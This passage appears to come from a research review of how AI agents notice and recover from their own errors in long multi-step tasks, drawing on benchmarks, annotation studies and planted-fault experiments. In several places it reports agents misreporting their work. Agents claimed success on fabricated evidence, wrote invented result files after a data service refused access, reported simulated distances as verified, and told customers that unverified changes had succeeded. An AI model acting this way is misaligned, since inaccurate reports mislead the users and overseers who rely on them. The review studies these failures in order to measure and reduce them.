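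Repeated checking can reduce errors only so far. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models a system that repeatedly revises an answer, with one fixed probability of keeping a right answer and another of fixing a wrong one. Accuracy approaches a ceiling set by those two probabilities. In our example, endless rechecking of each step would lower the residual error rate only from 0.77% to about 0.58%. Even this is probably optimistic, since an agent that has overlooked an error once is likely to overlook it again.

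Checks can also fail because they add text or contain errors themselves. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers and keep a running total, and in one variant told them to verify the total as they went. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled up their context (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once), and their accuracy collapsed sooner than it did without the checks. Qwen3 models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while recalculating.

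### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats an error as either repaired or not and ignores how long it lasts, but an error can do harm before anyone finds it. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. Because all of these runs failed, we can't infer much from them about how quickly agents catch errors in general, but they show how much later work an early error can affect.

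Wang and colleagues also offer a model with three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. In their illustration, which uses invented numbers, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If the agent never recovers, only about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each contaminated step, about 60% do, because contaminated runs often recover before they fail irreversibly.

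With those odds, the agent eventually recovers from 83% of its errors before the damage becomes permanent. If the chance of permanent damage doubles to 10% per step, the recovery rate drops to 71%, even though the agent notices and repairs errors just as well as before. A recovery rate measured where actions are easy to undo may therefore overestimate how often the agent would recover where they are harder to undo.

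An agent can't undo some actions by going back to an earlier point in its own work. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs.

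The formula also leaves out the extra steps that repairs take. Duan and colleagues found that when agents recognised an error, they usually did so within about a step, but that recovery could take as many as 78 steps. If each repair in our example took ten extra steps, a 100-step task would grow to about 120 steps, and the success rate would fall from 76% to about 71%.

Agents sometimes undo their own corrections. In *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from errors, this happened in 18 of 168 plan-assisted runs where the agent had corrected an error. If agents undid one correction in nine and never redid it, the horizon in our example would shrink from 247 steps to about 149.

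An error can also make later errors more likely. Rahman and colleagues found that in software work, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step but only 3.0% of the time after a correct one. In computer use, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Part of the gap may exist because errors cluster in hard tasks, but experiments that plant errors in a model's context suggest that earlier errors also cause some of the later ones.

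In the simple formula, further errors after an unrepaired one make no difference because the task is already lost. They matter when the agent could still have recovered, because they give it more to fix. If every wrong step has a 40.4% chance of leading to another, and each needs its own repair with an 86% chance of success, the agent fixes all the errors only about 79% of the time. Its horizon then falls from 247 steps to roughly 160.

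All these omissions make the formula too optimistic, but it is also too pessimistic in that it counts errors that don't matter as failures. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only 5% to 10% of the tokens in a text depend on distant context, and that the success of a long output depends mainly on these key tokens. They propose separate error rates for the key tokens and the rest. If the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, the chance of success falls more slowly than (1 − e)ⁿ predicts. They based the argument on other people's findings, and nobody had measured all its quantities together on one test.

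Likewise, if only 10 steps in a 100-step task can ruin it, an agent that has a 2% error rate and never recovers finishes 82% of the time. An agent's horizon also depends on which errors it repairs. If four errors in five are harmless, one agent could reach a recovery rate of 86% by fixing all the harmless errors and 30% of the harmful ones, while another could reach the same rate by fixing all the harmful errors and most of the harmless ones. The first agent would have a horizon of 247 steps, and the second would never fail.

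### What "limiting factor" means

People often call poor error detection the limiting factor on long tasks. To make that claim testable, we define the limiting factor as the quantity whose feasible improvement would lengthen the horizon most, with everything else held fixed. The candidates in the formula are the error rate, detection, repair, and the frequency and harm of false alarms.

A given increase in dr, the share of errors an agent repairs, lengthens its horizon more when dr is already high. If the agent never recovers from errors, raising dr by seven percentage points lengthens its horizon from 34 steps to 37, while halving its error rate lengthens it to 69. If dr starts at 86%, the same increase lengthens the horizon as much as halving the error rate does. To double the horizon through recovery alone, an agent has to halve the share of errors it leaves unrepaired, for example by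 raising dr from 0 to 50%, from 33% to about 67%, or from 86% to 93%.

A low recovery rate therefore doesn't by itself show that recovery is the limiting factor. It leaves plenty of room for improvement, but each percentage point gained helps little at first, and the agent may have no realistic way to notice the errors it misses. When false alarms cause most of the harm, as in the lower half of the table, halving their frequency helps more than catching more errors or halving the original error rate.

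The share of errors an agent recovers from is its detection rate multiplied by its repair rate, so improving one helps more when the other is already high. In Dastidar's spreadsheet tests, a separate checking model caught about 20% of faulty results, and the system fixed about 75% of those. These estimates rest on only six rescued tasks and describe whole tasks rather than steps. Applied to steps as an illustration, with an error rate of p = 0.02, they would give a horizon of about 40 steps. Perfect repair would raise it to 43, while catching 60% of errors would raise it to 63. Detection would therefore be the limiting factor in that system, provided an improvement of that size is feasible.

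The best feasible improvement may also come from outside the agent. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used language models to solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that took more than a million moves. The puzzle involves moving a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time. They gave each move to a fresh model call, sampled several answers, and accepted an answer once it was a set number of votes ahead of any other, so no model had to notice its own error.

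By their formula, if each sample has a 2% chance of error, requiring a lead of two votes raises the 50% horizon from 34 steps to about 1,700, and a lead of four raises it to about 4 million. This assumes the samples err independently and the right answer is the most likely one. The method also needs a task that someone has already divided into small steps. On the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely helped a Gemma 3 model, possibly because its samples tended to share the same errors.

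## Counting errors and recoveries in ordinary agent runs

Researchers can plant faults to see whether an agent catches them, or they can read ordinary runs and mark the errors the agent made on its own. Ordinary runs contain the errors agents really make, in realistic proportions. But nobody knows in advance where those errors are, so the measured rates depend heavily on which errors annotators find and how they count them.

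### Marking an error from onset to recovery

For ReInBench, Duan and colleagues marked where each error began and, where they could, the steps at which the agent recognised it and recovered from it. For each error, they described the state the agent had to reach for the error to count as fixed, and marked the first step that met this description as the recovery.

In the flight search described earlier, a suitable criterion would be that the browser is back on Delta's site with the query under way, which was true at step 8.

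Under the criterion, annotators can't count an intention to fix an error as a repair. An agent that writes "I clicked the wrong field" has recognised its error but hasn't fixed it yet. The criterion shouldn't require a particular repair, though. Duan and colleagues accept either a return to an earlier state or a valid alternative route.

Annotators should also mark whether the agent recognized errors that it never fixed. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has a useful label that separates earlier failures the agent overlooked from those it saw but left alone and those it fixed. A full annotation would also mark false alarms, because any detection rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate. ReInBench can't supply that rate because it records only real errors.

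### What counts as one error

In ReInBench, annotators count an error that recurs after the agent has fixed it as a new error, but they count repeated failed attempts to fix an error as part of the same error. Each rule is sensible, but together they raise the recovery rate. Suppose an agent mistypes a date five times and corrects it each time, and also tries five times to repair a spreadsheet formula without success. It has recovered from five of six errors, a rate of 83%, although it solved only one of its two problems.

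Annotators also have to separate errors from exploration. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) doesn't penalise a first failed search but marks every repeat of a failed query as an error. *TrajAudit* (2026) counts a step as an error only if the agent has settled on a flawed direction, so trying out a wrong hypothesis and dropping it doesn't count. A looser rule would record that episode as an error followed by a quick recovery, which would raise both the error rate and the recovery rate without changing the number of errors left at the end. Uncorrected errors per run are therefore easier to compare across studies than recovery rates.

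Many studies of failure can't give a recovery rate because their annotators look only for the error that made the run fail. The annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) started at the failing test and worked backward to the earliest decision responsible for it. This method usually misses errors that the agent fixed. The annotators for *AgentRx* (2026) first marked every failure, including those the agent later recovered from, which is necessary for measuring recovery. They then picked out the earliest failure the agent never recovered from.

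### Who annotates, and what they miss

Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, annotated the ReInBench runs separately. After automatic checks, three researchers verified every label. When the models' labels differed, the researchers reread the whole run and discussed it until they agreed. They could see the models' labels and explanations while checking. This saves time, but it may have led them to accept plausible labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Duan and colleagues don't report how often the researchers agreed before discussion.

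Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, used a similar method on 1,794 runs of coding agents working at the command line. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people independently reviewed each failed run. Their agreement was high. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label. But both reviewers worked from the same draft, which may explain some of their agreement. Rahman and colleagues had two annotators independently identify the step containing the first mistake in each run, with a kappa of 0.73.

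Annotators can agree on a step that made no difference to the outcome. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 47 failed coding runs and restarted the agent many times from various points in each. They measured the agent's chance of success at each point as the share of restarts that succeeded. That chance didn't drop at 64 of the 95 steps that AI judges had labelled as the first mistake. A human annotator who didn't know the outcomes did somewhat better, with no drop at 5 of 10 labelled steps.

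This doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, because an error that the agent would usually fix does little harm but is still an error. Shen and colleagues criticise the two newest judges for marking a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Some of those marks could also be correct, since Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. The restarts show how much harm an error did, which someone reading the trace can only guess.

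Annotators are probably also more likely to notice an error when the agent remarks on it or goes back to fix it. If so, published detection and recovery rates are too high, because the errors missing from the count are mostly ones the agent missed too. Two models annotated ReInBench separately, so the overlap method described earlier for spreadsheets could help here, although it would still miss unmentioned errors that both models tend to overlook.

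Knowing the outcome can bias annotators in the other direction, since someone who knows that a run failed will look for an error that explains the failure. Shen and colleagues guarded against this by hiding the outcomes from their human annotator and mixing in successful runs.

### When the run ends before recovery

Duan and colleagues label an error "not recovered within the observed trace" if the run ends before the agent recovers. This wording is careful because an agent that errs two steps before a step limit has little chance to fix the error. An agent that declares the task finished, by contrast, could have continued.

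A fairer measure is the share of errors fixed within a set number of steps, such as five. It should exclude unfixed errors if a step limit ended the run before then, but count them if the agent stopped on its own. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, does the same for every number of steps at once.

Annotators sometimes discard whole runs as well. After checking for completeness and consistency, Duan and colleagues dropped 56 of 360 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 21 of 360 by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13 of 356 by Kimi K2.5. If the messiest runs were the hardest to annotate, the published figures make Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest of the three models, look better than it is.

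### What ReInBench shows

ReInBench contains 1,259 runs with 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them. Three models worked on desktop tasks such as browsing, editing documents and moving information between applications. They recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors, or 54.8%. GPT-5 worked on web tasks and recovered from 66 of 201 errors, or 32.8%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts.

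| Model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Recovered | Errors per run | Unrecovered errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.93 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.74 | 0.49 |

The two Claude models allow a rare comparison of how errors and recovery change as models improve. The newer model made about half as many errors per run as the older one and left 34% of them uncorrected, compared with 54% for the older model. As a result, it left about a third as many uncorrected errors per run. Making fewer errors contributed somewhat more to this improvement than recovering from a larger share of them. This is only one pair of models, and the counts are per run, not per step, but it is some evidence against the view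 that better agents differ from worse ones mainly in recovery.

Kimi K2.5 recovered from a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer uncorrected because it made fewer errors, which is another reason not to rank agents by recovery rate alone. On the tasks where all three desktop models made errors, the recovery rates were 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52.7% for Kimi K2.5, so the ranking by recovery rate isn't explained only by the models making errors on different tasks.

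The gap between desktop and web tasks is harder to interpret because the web runs used a different model and different agent software, and their records had no screenshots. An annotator who can't see the page may be unable to confirm that an agent fixed an error, which would make the web figure too low.

When agents recovered from an error, they usually did so quickly, in a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. These medians exclude the errors that agents never fixed, which made up two-thirds of errors on web tasks.

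In ReInBench, agents noticed somewhere between 39% and 88% of their errors. They recovered from 725 errors, visibly recognising the error in 553 cases and showing no recognition in the other 172. Duan and colleagues don't say how many of the remaining 678 errors the agents recognised but failed to fix. The detection rate is 39% if they recognised none of these and 88% if they recognised them all. Rahman and colleagues' figure falls within that range. Their agents never acknowledged the first mistake 38.5% of the time, so they acknowledged it about 61% of the time. But they usually did so only after an error message, and noticed the mistake without one in only about one run in seven.

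All four models in ReInBench are older than today's best, and the rise in recovery rate from one Claude model to the next suggests that current agents may recover more often. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) includes runs by newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but its annotators marked only the decisive error in failed runs, so it can't be used to update these rates.

### Does recovery make runs succeed?

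Duan and colleagues also compared recovery with task completion in 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. This roughly threefold difference is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that full recovery triples an agent's chance of success.

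Part of this link between recovery and task completion comes from how completion is tested. A test of the finished work will fail if a harmful error remains, so an agent can rarely complete a task without recovering from any such errors it makes. The connection is causal, but we can't infer from it how many more tasks an agent would complete if it got better at recovering.

Task difficulty could produce much of the rest, because a hard task makes errors harder to fix and also makes success less likely for other reasons. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. An agent recovers from all its errors in 85% of runs on easy tasks and 25% of runs on hard ones, and it completes the task in 75% of easy runs and 10% of hard ones. Suppose also that, among tasks of the same difficulty, recovery makes no difference to completion. Runs with full recovery would still succeed 60% of the time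 and the others 21%, almost exactly the gap in ReInBench.

The low figure for partial recovery also suggests that the groups aren't comparable. If each recovery helped, agents that fixed some errors should do better than agents that fixed none. Only runs with at least two errors can count as partial recoveries, so that group probably has more errors per run and harder tasks.

Task difficulty has distorted findings in this field before. Earlier studies had linked longer runs with failure. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents that attempted the same 500 tasks. When they compared agents on the same task, longer runs were associated with success.

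*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be, using a predictor based on how often an agent failed at each task, with no information from the run itself. Given one failed and one successful run from anywhere in the data, it rated the failed run as riskier up to 94.5% of the time. When both runs were attempts at the same task by the same agent, it could do no better than chance. A recovery rate could predict success in the same way, just by reflecting which tasks were easy.

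Comparing many runs of one agent on the same task could still overstate the benefit of recovery, because the errors the agent fixed may have been milder than those it didn't. Restarting the agent many times from just before and just after a recovery would measure the benefit more directly, by showing how much of the lost chance of success the recovery restored. Shen and colleagues used restarts to measure the effect of an error. In one run, the agent turned to the wrong part of the code at step 6, and successful restarts fell from 9 in 32 to none in 32. The method takes a lot of computation, since Shen and colleagues needed about 331 restarts per run, and it works only where software can rebuild the earlier state exactly.

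Duan and colleagues also found that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. They suggest that agents learn from recovering, but an agent that can fix a certain kind of error once can probably fix it again without having learned anything. Making the same type of error again also suggests that the agent hadn't learned to avoid it.

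### Where errors begin and how long they stay hidden

Zhao and colleagues' collection covers 1,184 failed runs by seven models, mostly from 2025. In each run, annotators marked the step with the decisive error, the step after which the agent never got back on track, and the step where trouble first became visible. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the median run was 27 steps long. The agent was typically off track for good by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble came only at about step 16.

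At step 2 of one run, the agent tried to move into the folder containing a project's repository. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder, and no error message appeared until step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository.

Such long delays are probably not typical of errors. They come from failed runs, where an error the agent fixed promptly can't be the decisive one. ReInBench includes errors that agents fixed, often within two or three steps. The two datasets are consistent if agents fix many errors almost immediately and the errors that remain tend to give little sign that anything is wrong.

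In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agent's trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. The agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 of those runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An AI made these labels, and Wang and colleagues give no figure for how often human annotators would agree with them.

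Wang and colleagues also report that no response to a problem fully removed the error. This was almost inevitable because they recorded the earliest fault whose consequences lasted until the final failure, which excludes any fault that an agent had fully corrected.

Zhao and colleagues compared failed and successful runs and found visible signs of error in 72% of failures and 74% of successes. Agents responded to at least one of these signs in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed runs before the run was lost. However, agents in successful runs had until the end of the run to respond, while those in failed runs typically had only about 12 steps.

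In 24% of the failed runs, the agent noticed that something was wrong but spent most of the remaining steps fixing the wrong thing. In 26%, it claimed success at some point on the basis of fabricated evidence. Rahman and colleagues found that the last step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of failed coding and computer-use runs, so the end of a run is a poor place to look for errors.

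## Planting faults to see whether agents notice them

Engineers have long used fault injection, which means planting faults in a computer system to see how it copes when a part fails. When researchers do this with agents, they know what is wrong and where it began, so they can count a fault even if nobody mentions it. This avoids the main weakness of annotation. Running the same tasks without the fault also shows how often the agent reports problems that don't exist.

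Researchers have planted faults in three places. They can make a tool return an error or a false result, put mistakes into the record of the agent's own earlier work, or start the agent in an environment that a failed attempt has left in a mess. Tools are the easiest to tamper with, but tool faults are the least relevant to whether agents catch their own errors.

### Loud and quiet faults in tools

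In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of how well models use tools. The tasks take place in small simulated systems, such as a file system, a trading account or a travel-booking service. The study tested six models in three pairs, each with a standard model and a reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before it acts) from the same family.

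Each of the 1,920 trials had either no fault or one of four planted faults. Three caused obvious errors: a tool timed out, disappeared, or rejected a parameter name as if someone had renamed it. With the fourth, the tool seemed to work but returned a corrupted value of the right type, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Some faults never took effect, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool, which left 1,694 trials to analyse.

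An AI judge decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It saw the tool call, the result and the agent's next message, but not whether the trial contained a fault. The judge agreed with a human on 86% of the 92 trials that both labelled (kappa = 0.69).

| Condition | Agent reported a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
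| Timeout (loud) | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool (loud) | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter (loud) | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Corrupted value (quiet) | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the loud faults and 58.8% of the quiet ones. The rates for the three loud faults were within one percentage point of each other, although each fault calls for a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message rather than to the content of what a tool returns. To notice a corrupted value, an agent has to compare it with something else it knows, such as the fact that a car's fuel level can't exceed its tank's capacity.

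Reasoning models noticed the planted faults less often than their standard counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Both groups recovered in about the same share of runs. The gap in noticing was clearest for the Qwen models. For the Claude models, it depended on the statistical method. One DeepSeek model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

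The judge scored agents on what they wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault and said nothing counted as having missed it. A reasoning model might notice the fault in its private thinking and change its approach without explaining why. That would produce the same pattern even if agents noticed faults equally often.

Telling agents to check their work didn't help. Kraishan added a line to the instructions of the two Claude models, asking them to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. Their detection rate for quiet faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. This resembles Allwood and Montgomery's experiment, in which people followed instructions to check but did so superficially. Kraishan also reviews an earlier study by Sun and colleagues in which a short warning did improve detection, but those models only had to accept or reject a single output and weren't in the middle of a task.

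### Why the fault-free runs matter

Agents reported a problem in 58.8% of trials with a quiet fault, but also in 26.8% of fault-free trials where the tool call had succeeded. Some of the reports after a quiet fault would therefore have occurred without it. If such false alarms are equally common with and without a fault, and independent of whether an agent notices a real fault, agents noticed about 44% of the quiet faults and 88% of the loud ones.

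The 26.8% is an imperfect false-alarm rate because the judge examined fault-free runs at their midpoint, while many of the planted faults occurred within the first two steps. An agent further into a task may have more to comment on, so a better control would examine fault-free runs at the step where the fault would have occurred. Kraishan sensibly left out fault-free trials in which the tool returned a genuine error, such as a failed login, because agents were right to acknowledge these.

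Recovery rates also need a baseline. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the environment in exactly the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Because models vary from run to run, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, 59.6% of runs matched a fault-free run. A timeout therefore lowered the match rate by about four points at most, which is within the normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the recovery rate.

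Agreement between fault-free runs ranged from 41.7% for three of the models to 84.4% for the standard Claude model. Differences in raw recovery rates between models would therefore mostly reflect how consistently each model behaves.

Checking only the end state can also miss harm. If an agent reads a corrupted account balance and passes it on to the user, nothing in the environment changes, so the run counts as recovered. Kraishan cites this as a reason not to take comfort in the finding that quiet faults barely lowered recovery.

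It also complicates measuring whether noticing helps. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those where they didn't. But quiet faults were both the easiest to miss and among the least damaging to the end state, which hides any benefit. Among trials with the same type of fault, agents were more likely to recover when they noticed it, but the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also controlled for differences between models.

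### Whether the agent had evidence of the fault

An agent can notice a quiet fault only if it sees evidence that contradicts it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checked whether such evidence had reached the agent in 1,191 runs of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. It tested five models, including some from 2026, and planted a fault in a task only if the same model had already completed that task without one.

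In one test, an agent asks the airline's system to change a booking, and the system reports success but changes nothing. The agent could discover this by looking at the booking again. In 101 of 141 runs, it relied on the false report, usually by telling the customer that the change had gone through. In 17 of those runs, the agent had already seen the unchanged booking. In 27 it saw the booking only after relying on the report, and in 57 it never looked.

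The agent overlooked evidence in front of it only in the 17 runs. In the other 84, it relied on the report without checking first. That may still be a serious fault, but paying closer attention to the screen wouldn't fix it. The models differed greatly in how often they checked. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged booking before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs and was misled in one, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never checked and was misled in all 30.

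Small features of the software also mattered. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the booking, the number of runs in which agents reread it fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and agents relied on the false report in all 115 runs.

Agents sometimes used a false value even when they had the evidence to reject it. In another test, the tool returned a booking with the return date changed to fall before the outbound flight. The contradiction was visible in that same result, but the agents used the impossible date in all 149 runs. This is worse than Kraishan's results for quiet faults would suggest, although He and colleagues measured whether agents relied on the false value, and an agent might express doubt about a date and still use it.

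He and colleagues also separate three outcomes that a single recovery rate would combine: an agent can avoid relying on the fault, stop believing it later, or undo what it has already done. In the booking test, agents that saw the evidence late stopped believing the false report in 26 of 27 runs, but 14 of the 17 that had seen it before their first error still believed the report at the end. These counts don't show whether anyone corrected what the customer had been told.

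### How the error reaches the agent

Even when a fault produces an error message, agents can respond differently depending on where the message appears. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with tool errors that called for different actions. After a temporary failure, the agent should repeat the call. If the error names a bad value, the agent should correct it, and if the tool denies permission, it should stop and tell the user.

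When the error message stayed in the tool's output, where agents normally find it, five of the first six models repeated the call after at most 37% of temporary failures. The same five nearly always responded correctly to errors they could fix or retry when Woo and colleagues removed the failed call and restated the error in a note next to the user's request. In some versions the note also told the model what to do, but placement affected several models even when the advice was identical.

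The same change caused another model, Llama-3.1-8B, to keep calling tools after errors it couldn't fix, even when the note told it not to call any tool again. When the researchers kept the failed call in the record and put the note in a new message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

Woo and colleagues then built this second arrangement into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, another test with planted tool faults, it raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 points for larger ones, but it made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. Woo and colleagues suggest that one better step may not change the final state of a long task. There was also probably little to gain, because most of Kraishan's loud faults hardly affected the end state and the software gave no advice about missing tools.

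A measured recovery rate therefore depends on both the model and the software around it. Two laboratories could test the same model with the same faults and get different rates because they format error messages differently.

An agent can also notice a loud fault and still respond dishonestly. In a small test with two Qwen3 models, Woo and colleagues had a data service refuse access. The agents wrote a file of made-up results in 5 of 12 runs without the added note, and in none with it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) likewise describes agents that sometimes invent results even with the tool's error message still in their context.

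### Mistakes in the agent's own record

Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in a model's own previous answers. In the running-total task, the model looks up one number per turn and adds it to the total. They controlled what share of its past answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They marked a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly, even when the total it started from was wrong.

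This design separates the effect of a long history on models' accuracy from the effect of errors in that history. When the history contains no errors, any drop in accuracy by turn 100 must come from the length of the text. Accuracy did drop in that condition, but it dropped further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Because the researchers set that share themselves, the extra decline can't be due to harder tasks producing more errors. That explanation remained possible for the clusters of errors that Rahman and colleagues found in ordinary runs.

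Larger models solved only the first problem. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the history filled with errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

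Reasoning models were the exception. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on maintained stable accuracy even when every previous answer was wrong. The researchers offer two explanations. Training that rewards right answers may weaken these models' tendency to continue a pattern. Their software also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model handles each turn more independently. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect.

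When Sinha and colleagues inspected the models' thinking, they found that it didn't refer back to the earlier answers. A model that ignores its earlier work can avoid copying its mistakes without ever noticing them. This is consistent with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models reported fewer faults.

The task is also far simpler than most work people give to agents. To see whether the effect occurs elsewhere, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three more realistic tests. They estimated that something similar happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which asks research questions, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They admit that such judgements are subjective, and an agent may also repeat a failed search because it has no better idea.

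In the running-total task, models were more accurate when the researchers showed them only the most recent turns, because they needed nothing older than the last total. In other tasks, deleting old mistakes can remove the record of what has already failed. Woo and colleagues' Llama model is an example of the problems that can follow.

### Starting from a failed attempt

A test can also start an agent from another model's failed attempt. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes such a test from Letta, a company that builds long-lived agents. Letta had a weak model, GPT-4o mini, attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and kept the failed attempts. Stronger models then had to finish the tasks, starting with the files and command history that the weak model had left.

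The five stronger models completed an average of 26.3% of tasks in the original Terminal-Bench and 11.2% in Recovery-Bench. Some of this drop may come from the choice of tasks, because those that GPT-4o mini failed are probably harder than average. A fairer comparison would have the models attempt the same tasks from a clean start.

The ranking changed too. Claude 4 Sonnet came first on Terminal-Bench with 34.8% but third on Recovery-Bench, where GPT-5 came first despite scoring 20.2% on the original test. *Recovery-Bench*, a conference version of the work, concludes in its abstract that resilience to a polluted context is a distinct measure of an agent's performance. With five models and one family of tasks, some of the reshuffling could be chance. Still, o4-mini also overtook GPT-4.1, which is suggestive because GPT-5 and o4-mini are reasoning models and GPT-4.1 isn't. That would fit Sinha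 and colleagues' exception.

Letta also varied what the new agent inherited. Agents did best when given only the altered files, worse when also given a summary of the earlier commands, and worst when given the complete record. The complete record seems to have misled agents more than it informed them, even though it showed what had gone wrong. The tasks were the same in each condition, so their difficulty can't explain the difference.

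Recovery-Bench only records whether the agent finished the task. An agent could delete everything, start again and succeed without noticing any particular error. The tested models are from 2025, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones. *ContinuityBench*, a newer framework, interrupts agents partway through tasks and varies how much they are told about the earlier work when they resume. It compares these runs with uninterrupted ones, but an interrupted task needn't contain an error.

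*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether agents notice errors. Its benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, has 1,216 test cases built from errors that agents actually made on desktop tasks. Human experts found the step that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes. The software replays the run up to the error, or a few steps beyond it, then hands control to the agent under test. An AI judge decides whether the agent recognises the error immediately, and a separate score records whether the agent completes the task.

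The best model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, recognised the error 65.4% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 33.9% of the time. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of tasks when it took control one step after the error, but 33.5% when it took control five steps after. Bu and colleagues think delay makes recovery harder because the environment moves further from the goal and the intervening steps mislead the agent. Agents also had much more trouble recovering from errors in planning or judging their progress than from errors in carrying out an action.

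The recognition rates have two weaknesses. The main results include no false-alarm rate, and an agent that needed one more screenshot to see the problem would count as having missed it. Some errors in ordinary runs could be identified only several steps later, so even a careful observer may be unable to pass an immediate test.

### How well planted faults stand in for real errors

A tool's fault isn't the agent's error. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) study what they call external failures, where a plan fails for reasons beyond the agent's control. An agent that trusts a false success message may have acted reasonably on what it knew, in which case it hasn't made an error in the sense used for ordinary runs. A detection rate for tool faults is still useful, but it measures how critically an agent reads its tools' output, which may differ from how critically it reads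 its own work.

There is some direct evidence that models respond differently to an error when it appears to be their own. In an experiment that Woo and colleagues describe, models saw a false claim in identical words, either as their own thought or as something from a user, a tool or a stored memory. On mathematics and logic problems, they explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from one of the other sources. If the same holds in longer tasks, tests with faulty tools will overestimate how often agents catch their own errors.

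Results from ordinary runs suggest the same thing. Rahman and colleagues' agents noticed their first mistake without an error message in only about one run in seven, far below Kraishan's 58.8% for quiet faults. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since some of Rahman and colleagues' agents saw an error message before they had much chance to notice the mistake themselves. But the gap may also arise because a wrong plan usually fits what the agent expects, while a corrupted number may not.

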